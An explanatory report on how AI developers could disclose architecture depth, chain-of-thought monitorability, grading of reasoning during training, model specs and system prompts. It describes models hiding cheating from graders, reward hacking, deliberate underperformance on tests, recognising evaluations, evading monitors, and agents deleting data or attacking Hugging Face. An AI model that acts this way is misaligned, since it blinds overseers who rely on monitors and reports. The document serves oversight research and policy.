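Redwood Research published its reporting proposal on 10 September, about a week after Pachocki's statement. It wants each company to report the depth of every general-purpose model that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes prototypes that never leave the company, but not specialised image generators. A company can abandon a hard-to-monitor design more easily at the prototype stage than after building a product around it.

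The company would publish the rough spread of depths across these models. Ideally it would give the largest depth among models in more than trivial use and the depth of typical models that its staff use widely. It would also publish its method, with any trade secrets removed, apply the same method to an open model, and give its own figures as multiples of the result. A report might include a sentence such as this (the figures are invented):

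Our deepest covered model, at full context length and the highest loop setting in use, is 1.6 times as deep as Gemma 3 27B when measured by the same method.

Anyone could check the calculation for Gemma. Using a multiple also makes it matter much less whether the company's method resembles Google DeepMind's or Redwood's. The multiple reveals fairly little to competitors, since many combinations of layers, width and loops would give 1.6. Pachocki's statement would have been much more useful if it had referred to an open model instead of GPT-4.

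To answer Greenblatt's question about the dial, the company would also have to state the greatest depth at which the model runs well, whether or not it currently uses that setting. Sheffield and colleagues mention this as useful extra information.

The Gemma calculation doesn't show whether the company's figure for its own model is true. To check that figure, Redwood Research proposes that an outside evaluator interview employees, who would also have a way to tell the evaluator if the report is false. The evaluator would not need to see the architecture. This method suits depth fairly well because many engineers know roughly how many layers and loops a model has, so a company that lied would need all of them to keep quiet. Interviews would be worse at catching an honest mistake in the calculation, because the evaluator couldn't redo it.

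The method also depends on employees feeling free to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. According to *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, they had been raising concerns that OpenAI might be making it easier for its models to conceal their thinking. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had backed Pachocki's account of Astra's depth a month earlier. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator the company had invited in. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the dismissals might make an engineer hesitate to be interviewed. A company that adopted Redwood's proposal could reduce this problem by stating in writing what staff may tell the evaluator.

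Besides a depth figure, Redwood Research asks companies to share their evidence on how well people can monitor their models. Independent experts would review this evidence, for example every six months and perhaps also whenever a new design greatly increased depth. Each company would publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky and what evidence would persuade it that one was safe. It would also say roughly how much research computing and how many staff it devotes to such designs. Redwood accepts that this would expose some intellectual property. The depth figure is the easiest part to produce because the program that calculates it runs in seconds, though a company with a new design would need to add some formulas and have someone check them.

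### Testing models without a chain of thought

Depth shows how much hidden reasoning an architecture has room for. To find out how much a trained model can actually do, researchers can make it answer without a chain of thought. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) does this to estimate time horizons for leading models. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate.

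*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, whose author worked on that study, reports that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its time horizon without a chain of thought. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six. But the author has little confidence in the exact number, because the open models in the comparison also differed in other ways, and expects extra loops to help less than extra layers.

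A longer horizon doesn't necessarily make a model better at deceiving its overseers. The essay cites Joey Yudelson's rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on a test called SHADE-Arena. The essay's author doubts that twice GPT-4's depth would be enough to plan a reliable way to fake the records of a model's actions, but thinks 10 or 20 times might be. These are informed guesses, and nobody has tested them on a large looped model.

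Redwood Research suggests that companies could report this kind of measurement alongside depth or instead of it. A company would score models with and without a chain of thought on a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It would then check whether a new design had raised the score without a chain of thought by more than past trends would predict, given the rise in the score with one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two scores had usually risen by the same amount. If a new design raised the score with a chain of thought by 5 points and the score without one by 15, the model would be doing much more of its reasoning without writing it down.

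The main difficulty is getting a model to show what it can do. A model that normally thinks in writing may not try hard when it has to answer immediately, and it might deliberately underperform. Researchers can train it on similar tasks first, but heavy training may teach it new skills. Sheffield and colleagues prefer depth as their main measure partly because of this difficulty and partly because researchers can't test a model before it exists.

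Outsiders can run a version of the test themselves if a service lets them switch off the chain of thought. They could give each new snapshot the same private set of problems, ranging from two dependent steps to fifty, and allow only short answers, because models sometimes reason in the answer instead, for instance in code comments. They would also have to trust that the switch works, since a service could let the model think first and hide the text. A higher score would not disprove a company's depth report, because better training or a wider network could also raise the score. But if the score jumped while the reported depth stayed the same, an evaluator interviewing the company's engineers would have good reason to ask about loop settings and shared caches.

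## Does the written reasoning still show what the model is doing?

The written reasoning of leading models still reveals a good deal about what they are doing, but in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported signs that it was becoming harder to rely on. An architecture's depth limits how much reasoning a model can leave unwritten, but it does not determine how much a reader can learn from what the model writes. That depends on monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a task. The monitor is usually a second language model that reads the first model's text and flags anything suspicious.

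### Why a decline could go unnoticed

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues for tracking whether a model's written reasoning still shows what the model is doing. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among those who wrote it.

A chain of thought might be informative for two reasons. Some tasks take so many steps that a model has to write down intermediate results. On easier tasks, it may write out its reasoning only from habit. Both kinds of written reasoning have been useful. When models exploited a flaw in their training or followed a malicious website's instructions, their reasoning often showed it, sometimes in words as blunt as "Let's hack". Researchers have also read chains of thought to find broken tests and to notice when a model had identified its situation as a test.

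Nobody knows how much of this success came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much came from habit, which training can change. Korbak and colleagues worry that longer reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final result, could let the text drift away from readable English. Rewarding the reasoning itself could make it a less accurate account of what the model is doing. Rewarding pleasant answers might have a similar but weaker effect, because the same weights produce both the answer and the reasoning. A new architecture could also remove the need for models to write out their reasoning.

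None of these changes has to affect the answers. A hospital could get the same X-ray readings as before from a model whose written reasoning no longer mentioned what influenced them. Even someone reading the chain of thought might miss the change, because we would expect harmless-looking text from both a harmless model and one that did the harmful part of its thinking in its activations. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked developers to test monitorability periodically and publish the results, methods and limitations in their system cards.

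The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, took up much of this advice. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends that companies develop standard tests and report the results, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, and let monitorability scores guide their decisions. The recommendations on training and architecture apply only "all else equal", and companies would report results "as appropriate", so it would be hard to show that a company had broken any of these norms. The Forum does not recommend publishing raw chains of thought, because public readers would give companies a reason to tidy them up. If a company followed this advice, most outsiders would see its scores without seeing the reasoning itself.

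### Five links in a chain

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a short list of scores to publish. It updates a July version by Davies and Oliver Guest. Davies and Bearman break monitoring into five conditions, each of which depends on the ones before it, and choose an indicator for each. The table gives their own ratings of how useful and practical each disclosure would be.

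| Condition | Indicator | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Access to the raw text for qualified third parties, with relevant details of the architecture | 22 for access, 17 for architecture |
| People can read it | Naturalness | 18 |
| It reflects the computation that the model performed | Faithfulness, in three kinds of test | 19, 19 and 20 |
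| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | 19 |
| It adds to what the model's actions already show | Uplift | 16 |

Access is a permission, and outsiders need it to check the other four. The disappearance of raw reasoning from the service that evaluators use would also be an early warning that a company had moved away from text. Davies and Bearman ask for architecture details as well, because a model could keep writing while doing more of its reasoning without writing it down. They would limit access to evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. METR has already received raw chains of thought from several developers under agreed terms.

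Naturalness is a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). An AI grader, calibrated against human ratings, judges whether a person who shares the user's language could follow the reasoning without help, regardless of whether the reasoning is right. The July version of the proposal instead measured the proportion of tokens that were human language, so reasoning that used ordinary words in a private sense would presumably have scored well. Developers would report the average naturalness score for each type of task, using only tasks that the model solved. This average can hide illegible reasoning. If nine chains in ten score 4 and the tenth scores 0, the average is 3.6, even though a monitor can't follow the tenth.

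Readable text can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways this happens and match each with a test.

The model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification for it. In a cue test, the tester checks for this by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it. The misleading notes in the Seoul X-ray study would make good cues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a note changes a model's answer on 40 of 100 images, and the chain of thought names the note as a reason in 30 of those 40 cases, or 75%. Some of the 40 answers might have changed anyway, so the tester also needs to run the model repeatedly without the note.

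The model may instead need the extra computation that writing gives it, even though the words don't describe that computation. To test for this, researchers alter or remove part of the reasoning and see whether the model does worse. If scrambling the reasoning only lowers accuracy from 90% to 88%, the model probably relied little on what it said.

The exact wording of the reasoning may also carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. A paraphrase test rewords the reasoning, keeps its apparent meaning and checks whether the model's accuracy drops. A small drop is weak evidence of hidden information, because a clumsy rewording can also lose information that any reader would have seen.

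Since no single test catches all three, Davies and Bearman want companies to publish results for the whole set of tests in several subject areas, before and after post-training. The comparison would show whether post-training had made the reasoning less faithful.

Detection is measured by the share of harmful behaviours that get past the monitor in standard scenarios. It can be poor even when the text is readable and faithful, for instance if the monitor is too weak or accepts a bad excuse in the chain of thought. A company would also have to say how the monitor it tested differs from the one it uses. Neither disclosure helps if the monitor is switched off. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's statement that its monitoring would probably have caught its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face if the monitoring had been running.

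### How the indicators were chosen

Davies and Bearman chose from 21 candidates drawn from research papers, company disclosures and their own five conditions. Each candidate received 1 to 5 points for how informative it is, whether a validated method exists, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily a developer can collect it, and how likely companies are to agree to it.

Third-party access scored highest, with 22 points, including full marks for information, method and verification. Disclosure of any training intended to keep a model monitorable scored lowest, with 11. Training pressure on the chain of thought is the best documented cause of hidden reasoning, and disclosing it earned full marks for information. But that disclosure scored only 12 overall, because outsiders can't verify it and companies regard it as highly sensitive. The disclosures on the final list are therefore much better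 for detecting a decline in monitorability than for identifying its causes.

These scores are not very firm, and Davies and Bearman call the precise rankings indicative. Davies assigned the scores and Guest reviewed them. They then showed the top-scoring indicators to about ten researchers, some of them at AI companies, and asked whether the scores were reasonable and whether anything was missing. The researchers' agreement is little help in judging whether the other candidates deserved their low marks. The scale defines only 1 and 5, so the scores in between are a matter of judgement. Two of the five conditions ended in a tie, which the authors broke by choosing the more direct measure.

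The scores have also been a poor guide to what companies disclose. Access scored 4 out of 5 for likely agreement, but none of the three leading developers provides it in full. Uplift scored 3, and all three report it in full by Davies and Bearman's own count.

### Working out uplift

Uplift is how much better a monitor performs when it can read the chain of thought in addition to the model's actions. Calculating it requires a score for the monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed one, along with 13 evaluations, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI paper behind the company's 2025 article.

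The evaluations fall into three types. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In a process test, the model solves a problem with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of a few theorems, and the monitor tries to identify which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor tries to predict something that researchers can measure independently, such as whether the model cheated to pass a coding test.

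OpenAI calls the score g-mean². According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it depends on two rates. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. In statistics, the g-mean of two such rates is their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Squaring it gives the product itself:

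g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For intervention tests, OpenAI also filters the cases to reduce the effect of noise.

In a hypothetical example, a tester has 100 runs in which a model cheated and 100 in which it didn't, and the same number of each from a newer model.

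| Model and what the monitor sees | Cheating runs flagged | Honest runs cleared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, actions only | 50 | 90 | 0.45 |
| Older model, actions and chain of thought | 80 | 90 | 0.72 |
| Newer model, actions only | 60 | 90 | 0.54 |
| Newer model, actions and chain of thought | 70 | 90 | 0.63 |

The uplift is 0.72 − 0.45 = 0.27 for the older model and 0.63 − 0.54 = 0.09 for the newer one. Half of the fall is good, because the newer model's actions reveal more, but the other half is bad, because the monitor catches fewer cheats even when it sees everything. A company that published only the uplift would hide these two changes. Davies and Bearman ask for separate results from monitors that see only actions, only the chain of thought, or both, broken down by type of threat.

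The score also doesn't reflect how rare misbehaviour is. If one run in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor that cleared 90% of innocent runs would wrongly flag about 1,000 runs for every harmful one. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a monitor could still be useful where it is easy to make the model try again, so the score a monitor needs depends on how it is used.

OpenAI reported encouraging results from these tests in December 2025. Reading the chain of thought was substantially more effective than watching actions and final outputs in almost every setting. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs had not made models materially harder to monitor.

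### What the companies reported in 2026

Nine months later, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported in the system card that the model showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page summary published the same day, lists this decrease fifth among the seven most important things to know about the launch.

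OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At most lengths of reasoning, a monitor given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra, as did a monitor given everything. A monitor given only actions did better. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. When both models ran at medium effort, Astra scored lower in almost every test environment, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI compared chains of similar length. The medium-effort comparison better reflects what a monitor will have to work with in practice, while matching the lengths shows whether the writing itself has become less informative.

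In two environments it had, even at longer lengths. In one of them, a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, the cue shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers there still acknowledged the cue more often than Sol's did. Astra was therefore the more candid model for a hospital that sees only final answers, but it was harder to monitor from its reasoning alone.

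Some of the better results from actions are not reassuring either. In one test, both models secretly passed on confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid them less skilfully. The choice of monitor may also exaggerate the decline. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor both models, and Sol may be better at following reasoning in its own style.

Astra can also do much more without a chain of thought. Testing by the UK AI Security Institute suggests that the tasks it can manage this way may be about ten times longer than before. It also has much more control over its written reasoning. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.5 had managed this only 1.7% of the time, and Sol 16.1%. A model with this ability might shape its reasoning when it knows that someone is watching, though it won't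 necessarily do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning on a task that it could only do by reasoning in writing.

Outside evaluators could check only part of this. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and could see its chain of thought on two of those days. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead.

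Anthropic's evidence is mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, the company has raised concerns about how well its models' reasoning can be monitored, particularly in its most powerful models, the Mythos class. It reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had "slightly increased" control over its chain of thought compared with the earlier Mythos Preview. Its audits still find some unfaithful reasoning, but less in more powerful models.

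Davies and Bearman quote Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, which found that monitoring Argon is "more challenging compared to past models", although its reasoning remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Google also found that Argon has no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro when the chains are equally long. This offers limited reassurance because, as Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had more such control than any current model, and nobody knew because the test did not exist when Google released the model.

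Cheng also quotes a result from a small experimental run in which Google's training put pressure on the chain of thought. The share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures are evidence of a risk from such training, not of how Argon behaves.

The three companies' results can't be combined into a ranking:

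| | OpenAI, Astra | Anthropic, Mythos class | Google, Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over reasoning | 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Slightly higher than Mythos Preview | No higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro at equal length |
| Detection | OpenAI's own suite, with separate tests in which the model tries to avoid detection | Several adversarial datasets, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena | LinuxArena, an internal version of it, and planted temptations |
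| Uplift | Actions, reasoning and both | With and without reasoning on SHADE-Arena | Actions, reasoning and both |

Each company measures change against its own earlier model, and those models started from different levels, so "no higher than before" at Google could mean more control than "substantially higher" at OpenAI. The tasks and measures also differ. Anthropic and Google both use LinuxArena, but even its results would change with a different monitor or limit on false alarms. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint about Google's 217-page report. He says that it often gives scores without enough information to interpret them, and that Google switches between earlier Gemini models so that Argon always wins the comparison.

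Davies and Bearman checked the three companies' latest cards and recent research against their five indicators. All three companies got partial marks for the first four and a full mark for uplift. The marks are coarse. Google gets partial credit for faithfulness because of separate research papers, although it does not systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports. Anthropic gets full credit for uplift because of SHADE-Arena, although reporting on a single domain or method normally earns only a partial mark. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator, although four of the five were reported only partially. They recommend that evaluators with access inside the companies repeat the audit.

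### One fixed test or a choice of tests?

One remedy is to make every company run the same test, so that outsiders could compare companies and no company could pick the test that suited it. Korbak and colleagues want developers to converge on standard evaluations, and the Frontier Model Forum hopes these will give each model "a concrete score".

Davies and Bearman repeatedly complain about the lack of standard methods but don't prescribe any. They specify what information a company should report and let the company choose the test, which was the main advice of the researchers they consulted. A company that knows the test in advance can improve its score without making its model any easier to monitor. Using several different indicators gives some protection, because excellent faithfulness scores alongside a poor detection rate would look odd.

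Tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI expects monitors to have fewer cases to catch as models misbehave less in evaluations, and it already omits from Astra's card the results of outcome tests with fewer than three positive cases. Models also recognize tests more often. In simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A standard fixed before anyone had thought to measure control over reasoning would not have covered what Cheng noticed about Gemini 3.1 Pro.

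These are good reasons to replace tests regularly, but they don't justify letting each company use a different one at the same time. Redwood Research's idea of using an open model as a common reference for depth would also help here. A company could choose its own test if it also ran that test, with the same monitor, on a named open model. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 when it ran its suite on three models from other developers whose full chains of thought were available. When a company changed tests, it could run both the old and new versions for one release, so that readers didn't mistake a change of method for a change in the model. This would make comparisons better but not exact, because two tests might still rank the same models differently.

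Outsiders can make some comparisons themselves. Davies and Bearman cite a study by Mayne and colleagues that tested the faithfulness of 18 frontier models, and METR has developed its own monitorability benchmark. But outsiders can test a monitor that needs raw reasoning only on models whose developers provide that reasoning.

### Disclosed and released anyway

Davies and Bearman had hoped that disclosure would damage the reputation of companies whose models became less monitorable. They also hoped it might reassure each company that its rivals were making the sacrifices needed to keep their own models monitorable. The Astra disclosure did draw significant scrutiny, including from US senator Chris Van Hollen, who called for a risk assessment. But OpenAI had released the model anyway, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. The company with the clearest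 report might also get the worst press, which would encourage others to be vague.

OpenAI justified the release mainly with evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 it flagged for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all of Astra's external work with tools.

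A monitor produced the flags, so if Astra is harder to monitor, some of the fall could reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The effect may be small, because the serious cases included conspicuous actions such as deleting data without permission, and Astra's actions were easier to read than Sol's. Apollo Research did not regard low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often mentioned being evaluated and Apollo had little time.

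In 2025, Korbak and colleagues described another option, which is to release an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. This is relevant to Astra because OpenAI found that the model's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could come close to a larger one's capability and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing. According to Davies and Bearman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind would go further and require developers to demonstrate that any move away from written reasoning does not make a model harder to monitor.

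OpenAI says in Astra's card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is well behaved, but it does not define the limit in that passage. If OpenAI named a test, a monitor and a minimum score before training its next model, outsiders could tell whether it kept the promise.

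## What can developers disclose about training and instructions?

A monitorability score can show that a model's written reasoning has become less informative, but not why. The cause may be that the developer rewarded or penalised the reasoning during training, and the developer can disclose in one sentence whether it did. It can also publish its specification of the behaviour it wants and the system prompt, which describe what it told the model to do.

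### Why grading the reasoning matters

The grader that scores a model's attempts in reinforcement learning may be a program that runs tests or a second language model that reads a transcript. If the transcript includes the chain of thought, the grader can reward or penalize what is written there, and training then changes how the model reasons.

Suppose a coding task is worth 10 points (all the numbers here are invented). A model that works honestly passes the tests 40% of the time and averages 4 points, while a model that rigs the tests always gets 10. The developer adds a grader that reads the model's reasoning and deducts 5 points whenever the model writes that it is going to cheat. Cheating openly now earns 5 points, still more than the average for honest work, and cheating without mentioning it earns 10. Because the grader penalises only the cheating that the model admits, training favours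 leaving the admission out.

Developers already train models not to show an intent to misbehave in their answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that the chain of thought may still show that intent, so it is worth reading. Grading the chain of thought puts the same pressure on it not to show the intent.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for thoughts that revealed it was cheating at coding tasks. The model learned to hide its intent and still cheated at a significant rate. In a small experimental run at Google, similar pressure more than tripled the share of cheating that the model did not mention.

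### What companies have said about it

In autumn 2025, OpenAI claimed that it did not train against the chain of thought, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI did not say whether they did. OpenAI had assured the evaluator METR that no training had directly pushed GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. That wording does not rule out a reward that has this effect unintentionally, such as one for reasoning that sounds careful.

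Anthropic was more specific that autumn in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which states that reinforcement learning included no rewards or penalties based on the content of the model's reasoning. The card says the same of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also admits that earlier stages of training used some reasoning text written by previous models, which is another way older habits could reach the new model. The changelog shows that Anthropic added this short paragraph on 5 December, after releasing the model.

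Anthropic has had trouble keeping to such a practice. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error let the reward function see the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. Redwood Research credits Anthropic for reporting these problems itself.

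In the same post, Redwood Research applauded OpenAI for seemingly having avoided the mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect such training automatically, ran it on past training runs and found that the company had made the mistake too. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task), according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Redwood's researchers follow this subject closely but could not see the error from outside. Even a sincere statement about training can be wrong if the company's own checks miss an error.

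### Did the accidental grading do harm?

OpenAI concluded that the grading probably had no substantial effect on how well people can monitor its models. It found that letting graders see the chain of thought made no easily measured difference to their scores. Its monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect, but it did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

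Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He was still concerned about a possible rare but important change. For example, a model might mention power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader might mark it down only in those. That would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 trajectories in a million (the review gives 150, apparently a slip). The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

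Whether 15 in a million is enough to teach a model anything depends on the total number of trajectories, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. If there were 100 million, about 1,500 could have taught the model to keep quiet, but if there were 100,000, only one or two could have. OpenAI did publish experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one affected more samples than the accident did in any released model, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change much. But those properties included how confident the reasoning sounded, and training could change a habit of mentioning bad goals at a different speed.

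The review also shows how much a reader's conclusion depends on trust. Someone who assumes that OpenAI's unexplained statements are true will find its case reasonable, but the reviewer found it "absolutely not convincing" for someone who assumes that the company selected its evidence. OpenAI had shown Redwood Research a draft, and the company added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before he finished. Sharing a draft this way is an easy way to improve a disclosure, though OpenAI still decided what to answer.

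### From a sentence to a check

A useful statement would include the snapshot's name and the share of training episodes in which a grader could see the chain of thought, with at least a rough total. It would also include what the grader was looking for, whether the exposure came near the end of training, and whether the developer also trained the model on reasoning written by earlier models. Redwood Research suggests also reporting how much the grader's scores change on average when it can see the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 2 points and seeing the reasoning shifts scores by 0.02 on average, the result is 0.01. A reader could then judge how strong the pressure on the chain of thought was, as well as how often it occurred.

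Collecting this information takes little work. Redwood Research estimates that one person could have noticed the larger Anthropic error in a few hours, and could have set up a process to catch most such errors before training in a couple of weeks. The simplest check is to read exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes. With an error rate of 8%, about eight of them would contain the chain of thought, and the chance of seeing none is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. To catch rare cases, a developer can use software to alter only the reasoning in many episodes and see whether the score changes.

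The published statement is easy to make, but it is a bare assertion, the lowest of the five grades of checking. Outsiders can hardly check it against other public facts. If a company denied grading its model's reasoning and the model's monitorability scores then fell, shorter chains of thought or a new architecture could explain the fall. Outsiders can't replicate the training either.

It would help a little if a named executive signed the statement in a document where a false claim had legal consequences. The company would then have a reason to run the checks before signing, though readers still could not test the claim.

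Retained logs would let someone check a developer's claims about training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the company recommends hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders and keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can edit afterwards. The first recommendation is not evidence about any past training run, but the stored records could provide such evidence if they also included what each grader received. A developer could publish a hash of the log when training ended, so that any later alteration would be detectable.

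An evaluator with access could then draw a random sample of grader inputs. If none of 3,000 sampled inputs contained reasoning, the evaluator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all grader inputs did. The evaluator would also have to compare the number of log entries with the number of training episodes, since a company could hide the problem by leaving out the affected episodes.

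Some evaluators are getting close to this kind of access. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, partly to examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the material they will receive includes reinforcement learning results with the available reasoning traces and rewards. If they also received the graders' inputs, they could confirm or refute a statement about grading. That would raise the statement from the first grade to the fourth, and only a cryptographic proof of the training itself would raise it further.

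Even a confirmed report of 0% would not guarantee that a model's reasoning is honest and complete. Redwood Research warns against focusing too much on this one cause, because training a model on an earlier model's outputs can pass on that model's habits, and rewarding answers can change the reasoning indirectly. Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's. He guesses that Claude doesn't clearly separate its reasoning from its answers, so training on the answers affects both, and he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause.

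### Specifications of intended behaviour

A model specification, or spec, is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called Claude's Constitution. The Model Spec includes a rule that models must never generate sexual content involving minors, and the Constitution includes an instruction for Claude to avoid drastic or irreversible actions. According to *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, by Alan Chan of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers with published specs when he wrote it.

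A spec gives outsiders a standard to hold the developer to. Parents can see how a model is supposed to treat children, and users can report when it behaves differently from what the spec describes. But the spec is of little use if nobody knows whether the model follows it. Chan points out that a developer could respond to public criticism by editing the spec without changing the model.

Chan finds the evidence patchy. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3 Codex covers actions that destroy data, but does not clearly test whether the model pauses for approval when it should. He therefore wants each system card to give, for every behaviour in the spec, either a test result or a reason why there is none. Developers would repeat the measurements regularly after release, because very long conversations can weaken safeguards in ways that earlier tests miss. They would also keep a public collection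 of serious violations, recording how severe each one was, how they investigated it and what they changed.

Chan also asks companies to describe the process, including who is responsible for adherence, what level the company is aiming for, and whether employees can report serious violations. If a company published both its plan and what it did, readers could notice unexplained differences.

Anthropic has started to report on adherence, concluding in its card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model "adheres well to its constitution". Outsiders couldn't refute that sentence alone, because it doesn't define "well". A test result for a single rule is easier to check, particularly if the developer also publishes the prompts and the grading program. Outsiders can then rerun the test, which puts the result in the third grade. The company's description of its process stays in the first grade unless somebody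 with access confirms it.

Chan concedes that even accurate scores may be hard to interpret. Suppose one model follows a rule in 95% of tests and another in 98%. With 200 tests each, the difference is six tests, which could easily arise by chance. With 2,000 each, it is 60, which is very unlikely to be chance. Even then, whether 98% is good enough depends on the rule. It might be for a rule about expressing uncertainty, but it would be terrible for the rule about minors. Scores from different developers may not be comparable even when the rule has the same name, and a low score may only mean that the behaviour is hard to train.

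Some of Chan's other concessions are more serious. A company with something to hide would not put it in the spec, so a model that follows the spec perfectly could still be secretly loyal to the company or a government. The most important parts of the process, such as how the company generates training data, may be too commercially sensitive to publish. And pressure to report good scores could lead developers to make their rules vague or drop the difficult ones. Keeping every old version of the spec online would help with the last problem, because readers could see which rules the developer had removed.

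Chan suggests that specs might be more useful from the companies that build products on these models than from the developers, who serve too many kinds of customer to cover each field in detail. A company selling an X-ray assistant could promise that a misleading preliminary note will not change a correct reading. The hospital could test that promise with cases like the 73 from Seoul. GPT-5.5 would have met that standard in only 17 of the 73 cases (23%).

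### The system prompt

The system prompt affects the model's behaviour more directly than the spec does, because the model receives it with every conversation. It usually also contains practical details that a spec leaves out, such as which tools the model can use. A developer can change the prompt in minutes without retraining the model, and a small edit can have a large effect. Chan attributes the frequent antisemitic comments that xAI's chatbot Grok made in July 2025 to an unauthorised change to its system prompt. He notes that xAI's risk management framework from the following month described no measures to prevent another unauthorised change.

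Publishing the prompt takes little work, since it only requires copying a file. Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024, with a date for each version. These prompts do not apply to the API, where customers write their own. In May 2025, xAI began posting Grok's prompts to a public code repository, where anyone can see which lines the company has edited and when. This did not prevent the July incident two months later.

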